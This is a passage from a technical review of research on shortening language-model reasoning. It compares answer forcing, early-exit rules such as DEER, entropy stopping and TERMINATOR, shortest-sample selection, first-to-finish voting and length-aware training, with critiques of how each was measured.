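Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by removing the trained model's final answer and the marker that ended its thinking, adding the word "Wait", and letting it continue, up to four times per problem. With a 64K limit, this added about 2,600 tokens per response. Accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

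They take this as a sign that training compressed the reasoning itself and did not just teach the model to stop early. The result only partly supports that view. If the trained model still worked like the original and had only learned to stop sooner, one would expect "Wait" to restart the search and recover some of the lost accuracy. But even with the extra tokens, its AIME responses averaged less than 8,000 tokens, far short of the original's 27,300. In one printed example, the continuation only states that two methods have both given 25 and then ends. The model may have lost the ability to search for longer, or it may still have that ability and need more than one word to use it. Either way, the failure does not show that the model reached its first answer by a more direct route.

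### Who answers from the unfinished trace

A forced answer depends on both the trace and how the answer is produced from it. Nie and colleagues tested this by passing unfinished traces to a separate run of the same model, with thinking turned off and its own token budget. On 106 MATH500 problems whose traces exceeded a 1,024-token limit, this raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%.

A method built on this step first attempts each problem without thinking, then writes a trace only for those it fails to finish. It scored 74.0% on all of MATH500 with up to 4,096 tokens for the trace. When the researchers raised the answer limit to 512 tokens and retried failed answers, the score rose to 78.8%. This gain of nearly 5 points came from changes to the answering step alone, and it is comparable to some of the differences between forced and trained models.

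A different model can also answer from the truncated trace. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) took traces from seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and cut them at various lengths. Either the reasoning model then had to answer, or the end of its cut trace went to Jev, a commercial model that scores a fixed list of options without writing text. At 1,500 tokens, the reasoning models averaged 71.7% and Jev 75.8%. By 32,000 tokens the difference had disappeared, mostly because few traces were still unfinished.

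Jev received only about the last 1,000 tokens of each trace, while the reasoning models usually received everything they had written. To check whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues gave both the same final stretch of each of 6,500 unfinished traces. Jev scored 65.0% and the reasoning models 57.0%, so the amount of text does not explain the gap. How the researchers asked for answers explains some of it. With a stricter answering format, which they could use for five of the reasoning models, Jev's overall lead at 1,500 tokens was 2.9 points instead of 4.1.

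Jev's lead probably comes more from what it already knows than from how well it reads the traces. With no trace, it scored 68.0%, while the reasoning models scored 53.4% when forced to answer immediately. The first 1,500 tokens of reasoning added 18 points for the reasoning models and 8 for Jev. On GPQA, Jev averaged 78.3% from the question alone, above the 67.2% that Qwen3.5-4B reached after training with a 4K cap. Having Jev answer from the original Qwen's traces could easily erase the trained model's lead on GPQA, but the result would mostly measure Jev's knowledge of science. A fair test would have the same answerer read both models' traces and would subtract the score it gets when it sees only the question.

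This matters most where the gap between forcing and training is small. A better answering step could plausibly close the 7-point gap between the forced and trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA. It is much less likely to close the 26-point gap on AIME, which is not multiple choice, so the answering step would have to finish the mathematics.

### What equal limits can establish

Gemma's original model matches the trained one on AIME at 2K tokens when it is forced to answer there, so training has added nothing at that limit beyond what answer forcing provides. When the trained model does much better, as Qwen3.5-4B does on AIME at 4K, its traces must usually contain more progress toward the answer in the first 4,000 tokens than the original's do, a difference that stopping sooner cannot produce.

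The margin could mean that training created better openings or only that it made existing ones more common. Forcing an answer from each trace as it comes can't settle this, because it doesn't involve searching for the original model's best short traces. The training may also have taught the models some mathematics. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Zavidnyi and colleagues compare their models with versions trained on the same problems without a cap, a comparison that would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the cap.

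A comparison at equal limits also doesn't test early exit. A rule that stopped early on easy problems could let the model run well past 4,000 tokens on hard ones without using more tokens on average.

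## Early-exit rules, with and without hindsight

An early-exit rule can save more if it chooses better stopping points. Guan and colleagues calculated what a rule would achieve if it used hindsight to choose perfectly.

Their six models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 92,448 traces on 963 questions: 90 from AIME, 500 from MATH500, 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 175 from LiveCodeBench. For every cut in every trace, the researchers recorded the number of thinking tokens before it and the share of correct answers among the 16 sampled there. They then found the stopping points that maximize average accuracy while keeping average thinking tokens within a budget. They could solve this exactly because each trace has a limited number of cuts.

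### The best possible stopping points

Guan and colleagues solved the problem for three strategies. Routing gives each question either full thinking or none, for all 16 of its traces. A cap per question sets one token limit for all 16 traces, which can differ between questions. A stop per trace allows each trace to end at a different point.

A cap of zero means no thinking and a very high cap means full thinking, so caps can reproduce any routing choice. Separate stops can reproduce any cap by ending each trace where the cap would have ended it. At a given budget, the best accuracy therefore cannot fall as the strategy becomes more flexible. The table gives averages over the six models and four groups of questions. Budgets are percentages of the tokens that full thinking uses, and full thinking scores 72.3%.

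| Strategy | Budget that matches full thinking | Highest accuracy | Budget that reaches the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Cap per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Stop per trace | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

In the middle strategy, which Guan and colleagues call "fixed budgets", they choose a separate cap for each question after seeing how its traces turn out, so one question might get 500 tokens and another 20,000. A simple cutoff is the special case in which every question gets the same cap, so it can do no better than separate caps and probably does much worse. The 35.0% figure therefore does not mean that a simple cutoff could save 65% of the tokens without losing accuracy.

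Choosing a stopping point for each trace works better than capping length, partly because the best place to stop varies so much between traces for the same question. For two traces by the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the best stopping point differed by 20 percentage points on average.

Guan and colleagues also tested one published method for each strategy. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether thinking will help. Predictive Scheduling predicts a cap and, like several other methods, sets it before thinking starts. ThinkBrake ends a trace when the end-of-thinking marker is nearly as probable as the most likely other token. Each method fell below the best possible curve for its strategy, and the researchers call the remaining room for improvement substantial.

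### Why no rule could reach the ceiling

Some of that room is available only to a rule that has the answer key. With no thinking, the models already answered 36% of questions correctly on average, about half their accuracy with full thinking. Under a tight budget, the best choices use no thinking on these questions or on traces that will end in a wrong answer, because stopping those traces immediately does not lower accuracy. A deployed rule cannot easily distinguish a trace that will fail from one that is about to succeed.

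With the answer key, a rule can also stop a trace when the model happens to favour the right answer. On GPQA, accuracy at the end of a trace was 17.0 points below accuracy at the best cut, compared with 1.8 points on MATH500. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that switches between options may favour the right one for a while and then drop it. Stopping at that point gives a correct answer, but the trace may contain nothing that distinguishes it from points where the model favoured a wrong option.

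The budgets also count only thinking tokens. After each cut, the model could write an answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and the mathematics prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.6% on MATH500 with zero thinking tokens, presumably because it worked out many of the solutions in its answers. A run limited to 14.2% of the thinking tokens may therefore use well over 14.2% of the total tokens of an uncut run.

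Measurement noise raises the ceiling further. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 cuts. With 16 answers sampled per cut, the best cut will score about 75% on average, just by luck. Picking that cut would appear to gain 25 points, even though the model's true accuracy is the same at every cut.

Guan and colleagues checked how much this matters by using only some of the 16 answers. With 4 answers per cut, accuracy at the end of the trace was on average 11.07 points lower than at the best cut. The difference fell to 9.87 points with 8 answers, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. Sampling noise usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, and plotted against that quantity, the differences lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a difference of about 7 points, which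 would put the ceiling for separate stops near 79% instead of 81%. The extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that noise accounts for about a fifth of the apparent gain over full thinking.

Noise inflates the results of the other two strategies less, because a cap per question depends on averages over 16 traces with 16 answers each, and routing only compares two such averages. Part of the 5-point gap between caps and separate stops is therefore probably noise, although a ceiling of 79% would still be above the 76% for caps. Lucky cuts also lower the budget needed to match full thinking, so the true budget for separate stops must be somewhat above 14.2%.

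### Confidence in a trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, developed a rule called DEER that needs neither the answer key nor any training. It acts when the model writes "Wait", which often marks the start of a recheck or a new approach. DEER replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer. The rule then computes a confidence score from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens of that answer:

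confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the score is above 0.95, the model stops thinking and writes its final response. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model keeps thinking. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 scores 0.956, so the model stops thinking. If the last probability were 0.80, the score would be 0.919 and the model would keep thinking.

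DEER cut Qwen3-14B's token use by 43% on average across four sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, while average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.7%. On AIME 2024, tokens fell by 30% and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. On GPQA, tokens fell by 61% but accuracy dropped from 60.1% to 57.6%.

Some of DEER's benefit is the same as that of answer forcing, so its accuracy gains need not mean that longer thinking led the models to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues limited most responses to 16,384 tokens. Without DEER, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored only 23.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many responses must have run out of tokens before giving an answer. DEER raised the score to 31.3%, but switching off thinking also raised it, to 29.8%.

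Even with the extra time for trial answers, DEER shortened the wait for a response by 28% to 40% on two sets of mathematics problems. Writing the trial answers in parallel with the continuing trace increased the reduction to between 36% and 59%.

Yang and colleagues did not compare DEER with answer forcing at a fixed cap. Their token-budget baseline was an instruction in the prompt, which Qwen3-14B largely failed to follow, and its AIME responses grew from 10,859 to 11,573 tokens. They also tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model under a range of length limits. DEER did better at every limit, but the version without DEER was not forced to answer when it reached the limit.

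DEER did much worse in a later test reported in *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026). With Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 79.9% on MATH-500 and from 74.4% to 21.4% on AIME 2025. With thinking switched off, the same model scored 22.0% on AIME using less than a quarter of the tokens it used with DEER. Removing under a third of the tokens should not do that much damage, so the settings or the implementation may be at fault. Still, DEER does not seem to work equally well everywhere without adjustment.

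### Uncertainty after the end-of-thinking marker

A cheaper rule avoids trial answers altogether. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, look only at the first token the model would write if its thinking ended now. At each paragraph break, their algorithm temporarily adds the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final answer:", then computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

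entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all possible tokens)

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if two tokens each have a 50% chance. It usually falls as the reasoning proceeds and then levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. To detect this, the algorithm keeps a running mean and a running variance, giving each new value a weight of about 0.2:

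mean ← 0.8 × mean + 0.2 × entropy

variance ← 0.8 × variance + 0.2 × (entropy − mean)²

The entropy rule ends the thinking when the variance falls below a threshold. Each check takes about as much computation as writing one token. A rule that samples several answers and stops when they agree takes far more computation. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it needed at least 16 answers per check to work well, and those answers took up most of the tokens. On MATH-500, the entropy rule did about as well as a confidence score computed from five tokens of a trial answer, with about a fifth of the computation per check.

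Wang and colleagues also compared their rule with one cap for all questions, and forced an answer at the stopping point in both cases. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the entropy rule needed 12% to 22% fewer tokens than the cap for the same accuracy. This advantage is much smaller than the savings over full thinking that other papers report. The AIME result is uncertain because it comes from one trace for each of 30 problems.

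The advantage disappeared on GPQA. A saving appeared only among questions where the model's final accuracy was at least 80%, and selecting those questions requires the answer key. On questions the model could not solve, the entropy often never settled, so the trace ran to the 10,000-token limit. The rule therefore produced its longest traces on the questions where thinking helped least, whereas the best choice in hindsight would be to use no thinking tokens on them.

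The entropy can come from a different model than the one doing the reasoning. Using the entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop the traces of a 70-billion-parameter model still saved tokens compared with one cap. Much of the information about when to stop must therefore be in the text of the trace, and a trained model would not need special insight into its own knowledge to use it.

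### Classifiers trained to spot the exit

Nagle and colleagues train a classifier, TERMINATOR, to recognize when a reasoning model's trace has reached its answer. They sampled three traces for each of about 37,000 problems in mathematics, code and science. A second reasoning model then searched each finished trace for the point where the final answer was first derived, whether or not that answer was right. The classifier learned to tell tokens before that point from tokens after it, using the first model's last-layer activations. During reasoning, it makes a prediction at every token, and the thinking ends when at least six of the last ten predictions indicate that the answer has been reached.

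With Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR cut tokens on MATH-500 by 52% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. It cut tokens by 24% on AIME 2025 and lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, and on GPQA it cut tokens by 12% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Running the classifier slowed generation by about 11%, but the average time for a sample of MATH-500 problems still fell from 32.7 seconds to 14.1.

The classifier may do worse on hard problems partly because of its training data. The second model could not locate the answer in a quarter of the traces, and the median length of these traces was nearly twice that of the others. The classifier was therefore trained on fewer of the long traces that hard problems produce. It also depended on being trained on similar tasks. A version trained only on programming problems saved just 4% of the tokens on GPQA.

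This early-exit method leaves the reasoning model unchanged, but it requires training a separate classifier for each new reasoning model. Generating the traces and finding the answers in them took about 1,400 GPU-hours for one model. These requirements remove much of a learned exit rule's advantage in convenience over length-penalty training.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) defines the right moment to stop differently. The researchers force an answer after every sentence of a trace and measure the model's confidence each time. They call the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In traces by GPT-OSS-20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, which suggests that the model usually settles on its answer suddenly. However, they studied only traces in which the model was wrong without thinking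 and much more confident after it, so their analysis excludes problems where thinking made little difference.

They then trained a small classifier on activations from MATH-500 traces to detect when the model had passed the boundary. Stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first positive prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy on other MATH-500 traces. Waiting for five positive predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The classifier also worked on other tasks without retraining, though less well on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

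Scalena and colleagues compared the classifier with a baseline that cuts every trace at the same percentage of its full length, and the classifier did better at every setting. Nobody could use this baseline in practice, because the full length is unknown until the trace ends. But it gives longer traces more tokens, so the classifier's advantage must come from something other than telling long traces from short ones.

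A rule that stops at the boundary removes text that usually makes no difference to the answer but could still affect it. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers after the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces, the final answer changed 28% of the time. When they altered half of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, it changed 73% of the time.

### Adapting to difficulty

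Applying an exit rule to an unchanged model raises the adaptation ratio in all four cases below, which suggests that training is not the only way to make a model spend tokens according to difficulty. The easy problems are from GSM8K for DEER and MATH-500 for TERMINATOR, and the hard ones are from AIME.

| Rule and model | Tokens on easy problems | Tokens on hard problems | Adaptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
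| DEER, DeepSeek 7B | 1,484 → 917 | 13,765 → 9,839 | 9.3 → 10.7 |
| DEER, Qwen3-14B | 2,047 → 840 | 10,859 → 7,619 | 5.3 → 9.1 |
| DEER, QwQ-32B | 1,427 → 977 | 10,821 → 10,097 | 7.6 → 10.3 |
| TERMINATOR, Qwen3-8B | 5,037 → 2,425 | 14,499 → 10,970 | 2.9 → 4.5 |

DEER stops when the model is confident in its answer, and TERMINATOR stops when the answer seems to have appeared in the trace. Neither rule estimates how hard a problem is, but both tend to stop earlier on easy problems. Yang and colleagues found that DEER stopped fewer traces early as the tasks became harder.

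However, token savings match difficulty only loosely. GPQA is hard for Qwen3-14B, yet DEER removed a larger share of tokens there than on GSM8K, perhaps because a model can easily be confident about a single-letter answer. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the task. Gemma 4 usually settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. An early-exit rule will therefore save much more with some models than with others, however hard the problems are.

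Arora and Zanette's penalty seems to have raised the adaptation ratio more than the rules in the table did. Their savings on grade-school problems and AIME imply that the ratio rose by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the rules. The models and baselines differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a gap in this direction would make sense, because training can also shorten the reasoning that leads to the answer.

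### How far a better exit could close the gap

A similar estimate is possible for the gap on AIME between forced answers and training. The original Qwen3.5-4B used 14,300 tokens with forced answers at a 16K limit. The entropy rule's largest saving over a single cap was 22%, which would reduce this to about 11,200. That is still more than twice what the version trained with a 4K cap used for about the same accuracy. The rule might save more or less with this model, but it would have to save about 66% to match the trained version's token use.

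A perfect exit rule might compete with training at these lengths, since it could also stop immediately on problems the original model would get wrong. At the 16K limit, the original model gets more than half of the AIME problems wrong, and those problems probably use well over half of the tokens. The entropy rule tends to let the model keep reasoning on problems it cannot solve. To compete with training, an exit rule would therefore need to detect failure as well as success, but TERMINATOR and the commitment-boundary classifier learn only to detect that the model has reached an answer.

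## Choosing short answers from the original model's own samples

Unlike an exit rule, sampling can find a shorter route to the answer without any training, provided the original model sometimes takes one.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that the shortest of several sampled responses was correct for over 60% of questions with every model and dataset tested. Hassid and colleagues drew 20 responses per question from four open reasoning models with 32 to 670 billion parameters. They compared the response with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. The table gives accuracy and average thinking tokens on 90 problems from three mathematics competitions.

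| Model | Random trace | Shortest trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7% (12,270) | 63.4% (7,083) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 55.5% (11,218) | 60.0% (5,791) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% (14,685) | 71.1% (10,109) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670B | 78.2% (18,954) | 83.3% (12,750) | 58.9% (24,615) |

Hassid and colleagues left out every trace that hit the token limit, so the longest traces did not score lower merely because they were cut off. QwQ-32B's gain of 2.2 points amounts to only two of the 90 problems, but the accuracy gap between the shortest and longest traces is large for every model. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, choosing the shortest trace raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points for three models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the largest model.

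The advantage seems to depend on the model writing long traces. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024. Its shortest response was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for an average response. Sky-T1-32B, which wrote only about 900 tokens per GPQA question, did worse with its shortest response (40.9%) than with an average one (50.0%). Its correct and incorrect responses were about equally long. Picking the shortest response probably helps mainly by avoiding traces that went wrong and kept going, and a model that stops after 900 tokens writes few of those.

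On AIME 2024, a majority vote among the distilled model's responses scored 76.7%, ten points higher than choosing the shortest response. But *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that choosing the shortest response matched a majority vote for DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Qwen3-32B on 400 questions from AIME and LiveCodeBench.

### Length within a single problem

Part of the link between length and correctness comes from differences in problem difficulty. To see how much this matters, Hassid and colleagues sorted the competition problems into three equal groups by how often each model solved them. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest.

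Comparing traces for the same question, as the table above does, removes this effect. Correct traces were also shorter within each group, though the gap shrank as the problems got harder. For the distilled model, correct traces averaged 4,900 tokens and incorrect ones 13,700 on the easiest third of problems, compared with 10,900 and 17,300 on the middle third and 14,400 and 15,800 on the hardest. On the hardest third of GPQA, correct traces were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer for all four models.

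Even within a problem, shorter is not always better. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites an earlier study of AIME 2025 problems that had both right and wrong responses. The longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of these problems, but not in the other 28%. *To Think or Not to Think* measures each response's length relative to the correct responses for the same question. On partly solvable questions, where length matters most, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average correct length and lower for responses that were shorter or longer than that. The shortest response may therefore be too short, which would explain why QwQ-32B's accuracy dipped slightly when Hassid and colleagues chose the shortest trace from more samples.

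*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto et al., 2026) lists three possible reasons why wrong traces run long. First, a model may reach a dead end and repeat itself because it cannot backtrack far enough. Second, errors have more chances to accumulate in longer traces. Third, the GRPO training algorithm divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is then penalized only a fifth as much per token as a wrong answer of 2,000, so the training makes wrong answers longer. The paper cites a comparison in which accuracy fell more steeply with length for DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, which had such training, than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper classes as trained without it.

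Selection works whichever reason is correct, but a length penalty might not. If a trace is long because the model is stuck, making the model stop sooner gives a shorter wrong answer. Training a model to write short traces therefore may not improve accuracy the way selecting them does.

The short traces seem more direct. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model averaged 95 of them in correct mathematics traces and 352 in incorrect ones. Correct traces usually had fewer even among traces of similar length, although DeepSeek-R1 was an exception in mathematics. The original models' samples thus include solutions that involve less searching, not just traces that skip the last recheck.

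### First-to-finish voting and its cost

First-to-finish voting starts k traces in parallel, stops them all once m have finished, and takes a vote among those m. Hassid and colleagues break ties in favour of the answer with the shortest trace.

If L₁ to Lₘ are the lengths of the finished traces in order, every abandoned trace has also reached length Lₘ when it stops. The total cost is therefore

total tokens = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + (k − m) × Lₘ

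The waiting time depends only on Lₘ. With m = 1, the total number of tokens is k × L₁. For QwQ-32B with 20 traces, that is about 202,000 tokens per problem, 14 times as many as one ordinary trace uses, while the wait falls by 31%. For the Nemotron model, the total is about 142,000 tokens, nearly 12 times as many as one ordinary trace uses, while the wait falls by 42% and accuracy rises by 15.7 points.

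The method makes more sense for someone who already plans to sample several traces per problem. Taking the first trace to finish was more accurate than a full majority vote up to a total of about 45,000 tokens per problem for the distilled model, 60,000 for QwQ-32B and 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1, and less accurate above those totals. Waiting for three traces to finish beat the vote at every total, by about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000 tokens. Sampling more traces also shortens the wait, because a short one is more likely to turn up, whereas a full vote takes longer because it has to wait for every trace.

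These gains depend on hardware that can run all the traces at once. Each trace needs more memory as it grows, and Parascandolo and colleagues point out that the memory can run out before even the shortest trace finishes. If the traces must run one after another, the system can abandon each new trace once it is longer than the m-th shortest so far. Hassid and colleagues found that this uses more tokens than the parallel version but still beats a majority vote.

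Parascandolo and colleagues also object that stopping the long traces throws away some correct answers. They keep all k traces and give each vote a weight that falls with length, starting from

weight = 1 / (1 + e^z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the trace exceeds the average length. A trace one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and one that is longer by the same amount gets 0.27. The method then adjusts the curve to the test questions, using the majority answer in place of an answer key. In their tests, this was more accurate than keeping only the shortest traces, but it saves neither tokens nor time because every trace has to finish.

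### Skipping the trace

Another way to get short answers from an unchanged model is to fill in its thinking section in advance. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, used the single sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let the model write its solution from there. They tested this mainly on the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

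Without a reasoning trace, the model used between 2.0 and 5.1 times fewer tokens than with full thinking. It was about as accurate on two sets of theorem-proving tasks. On the mathematics and programming tasks it did worse with one attempt, but the gap narrowed with more attempts. Its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, caught up on every dataset by the largest k tested, which was between 16 and 64.

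Ma and colleagues then gave both versions equal token budgets and forced an answer at the limit. With 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 competition, the version that skipped the trace scored 51.3% and the thinking version scored 28.9%. At about 3,500 tokens, the thinking version scored higher on a single attempt, but the version that skipped the trace still scored higher when each had two or more attempts.

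Many short attempts are useful only if something can pick out a correct one. In theorem proving, the proof checker Lean does this perfectly, and parallel attempts without a reasoning trace matched full thinking with a seventh of the wait and a quarter of the total tokens. First-to-finish voting, by contrast, does not save tokens over a single trace.

Most mathematics problems have no checker. On AIME 2024, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, at least one attempt without a trace was right for 77.3% of problems. The best selection rule, a vote weighted by the model's confidence, picked the right answer for only 50.0%. Hassid and colleagues measured 71.8% accuracy for the same model on a single attempt with a full-length trace. The original model could therefore produce short solutions to many of these problems but could not reliably identify them. Training with an answer key might narrow the gap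 between 50.0% and 77.3% by making the correct short solutions more common.

### Training on the shortest samples

Munkhbat and colleagues trained each model to imitate its own shortest correct solutions. Training on the shortest correct solution from 16 ordinary samples per problem cut output length by 13% on grade-school problems and 10% on the harder MATH set, with almost no change in accuracy.

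Most of the 30% average saving came from putting worked examples by GPT-4o into the prompt before sampling, which brought the cuts to 36% and 24%. Sampling once with eight human-written examples in the prompt shortened answers more than choosing the shortest of 256 ordinary samples did. The examples changed no weights, so the models could already write in this shorter style. They rarely did so in ordinary sampling, which can therefore underestimate how briefly a model is able to answer.

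Imitation had an even smaller effect in a test by Hassid and colleagues. They had QwQ-32B write 10 responses to each of 1,000 questions, then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, longest or randomly chosen responses. On competition mathematics, the copy trained on the shortest responses used 5.8% fewer tokens than the copy trained on random ones and scored higher (57.9% compared with 56.3%). A single round of imitation can only move a model toward samples drawn beforehand. Reinforcement learning draws new samples from the updated model at every step, so the next selection starts from shorter responses.

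*Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its method trains on correctness with GRPO and further reinforces the shortest correct response in each group. It has no length penalty, so the only responses it makes more common are correct ones that the current model has just written. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over seven sets of mathematics problems.

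| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 68.9% |
| Correctness only | 5,998 | 70.6% |
| Correctness plus shortest correct response | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| Correctness plus Kimi's length penalty | 3,967 | 64.4% |

Training the model to favour its own short correct responses made its responses shorter and more accurate, though training for correctness alone produced about four fifths of the reduction in length. The length penalty removed another 1,200 tokens but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

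The training runs suggest a reason. Under both length penalties that Wang and colleagues examined, shorter responses in a group were at first more likely to be correct, but this correlation weakened toward zero as training went on. Early in training, then, a length penalty can save tokens just by favouring short responses that tend to be right anyway. Once these have become the norm, the penalty has to shorten responses in some other way, and in these runs that lowered accuracy.

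### A shortest length that can only fall

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to have evidence in *ExpThink* that training quickly creates much shorter solutions. They trained a reasoning model on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 math problems, and kept track of the shortest correct response so far to each problem. Over about 55 training steps, the average length of these shortest responses fell from roughly 5,500 tokens to 1,000, while the average length of all responses fell only from about 8,000 to 6,300. Bian and colleagues conclude that the model "rapidly learns to solve problems far more concisely".

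A record of this kind can fall as more responses are sampled, even if the model learns nothing. If an unchanged model gives a correct answer in under 1,000 tokens one time in 100, a group of 8 responses has an 8% chance of including such an answer, and 300 responses have a 95% chance.

The gap between the two curves also has other causes. The mean includes wrong responses, which tend to be long, while the record counts only correct ones. The method that Bian and colleagues build on this observation assigns the maximum length to any problem that has no correct response yet. If the plotted average uses the same rule, it drops whenever the model solves another problem for the first time, even with a long response.

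However, some of the fall could reflect a real change in the model rather than more draws. Covering all 40,000 problems even once in 55 steps would take about 730 problems per step. With smaller steps, few problems would come up often enough to collect hundreds of responses, unless the run used only part of the set. One could test directly for a change in the model by drawing the same number of responses from the original model and the step-55 model on the same problems, then comparing the shortest correct ones.

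The finished models provide better evidence. The ExpThink method gives full reward to correct responses within 10% of the record length and half reward to longer correct ones. After this training, Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2024 fell 62%, from 11,904 tokens to 4,581, with only one sample needed per problem, while accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.6%. Hassid and colleagues chose the shortest of 20 traces on the same problems, which cut length by 33% to 53%, depending on the model. The models differ, but training seems to produce responses so short that it would take far more than 20 draws to find them by sampling.

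### The wider dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have argued for longer about whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or only makes existing solutions more frequent. Their studies concern training for accuracy rather than brevity, and training for accuracy often makes responses longer. The studies usually start from a base model, which has had no reasoning training.

Much of the argument depends on pass@k. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up when both models get many attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites several studies in which base models caught up and, for large k, overtook the trained models, whose responses had become less varied. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ProRL's overall coverage, but their graph-colouring puzzles show that the base model can need many attempts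 to catch up.

Karan and Du asked whether sampling alone could also match the trained model on a single answer. They tried to sample from the power distribution, which favours traces with high overall probability under the base model. Their procedure generates a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. It repeats the rewriting several times before adding the next block. With three base models, the results nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500 and sometimes beat it on tasks outside mathematics, such as programming. The answers were also more varied than the trained model's, so pass@k was higher.

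A year later, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) showed in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. They behave more like a search that keeps the most probable text. A much simpler method reproduced most of the gains of one such sampler by generating several responses in parallel and periodically copying the most probable unfinished ones over the rest.

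Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match the power distribution directly, and it came much closer than the samplers had. The accuracy gains were erratic and depended on the model and task. But moderate training did raise pass@k, which suggests that favouring likely traces can produce correct solutions that ordinary sampling misses. The critique therefore weakens the case for the power distribution as a target but leaves open the possibility that base models have unused ability.

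*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling, but reinforcement learning was still about 9 to 11 points ahead. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling brought no consistent gain for two Qwen3 base models and trailed reinforcement learning by about 5 to 14 points. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which may have hurt power sampling. For one model, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling.

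This gap does not prove that reinforcement learning created new solutions. Power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities, while the training used an answer key, so the two would favour different traces even if both only reweighted traces the base model could already write.

Zhang and colleagues also traced most of the gain to a small number of word choices. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write each response but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. Training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the substitutions recovered 90.5% of that gain. They also lengthened the average response from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself. A few early choices can evidently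 determine a response's approach and length. Length-penalty training could shorten responses in the same way, but this experiment does not test that.

### How rare the short solutions are

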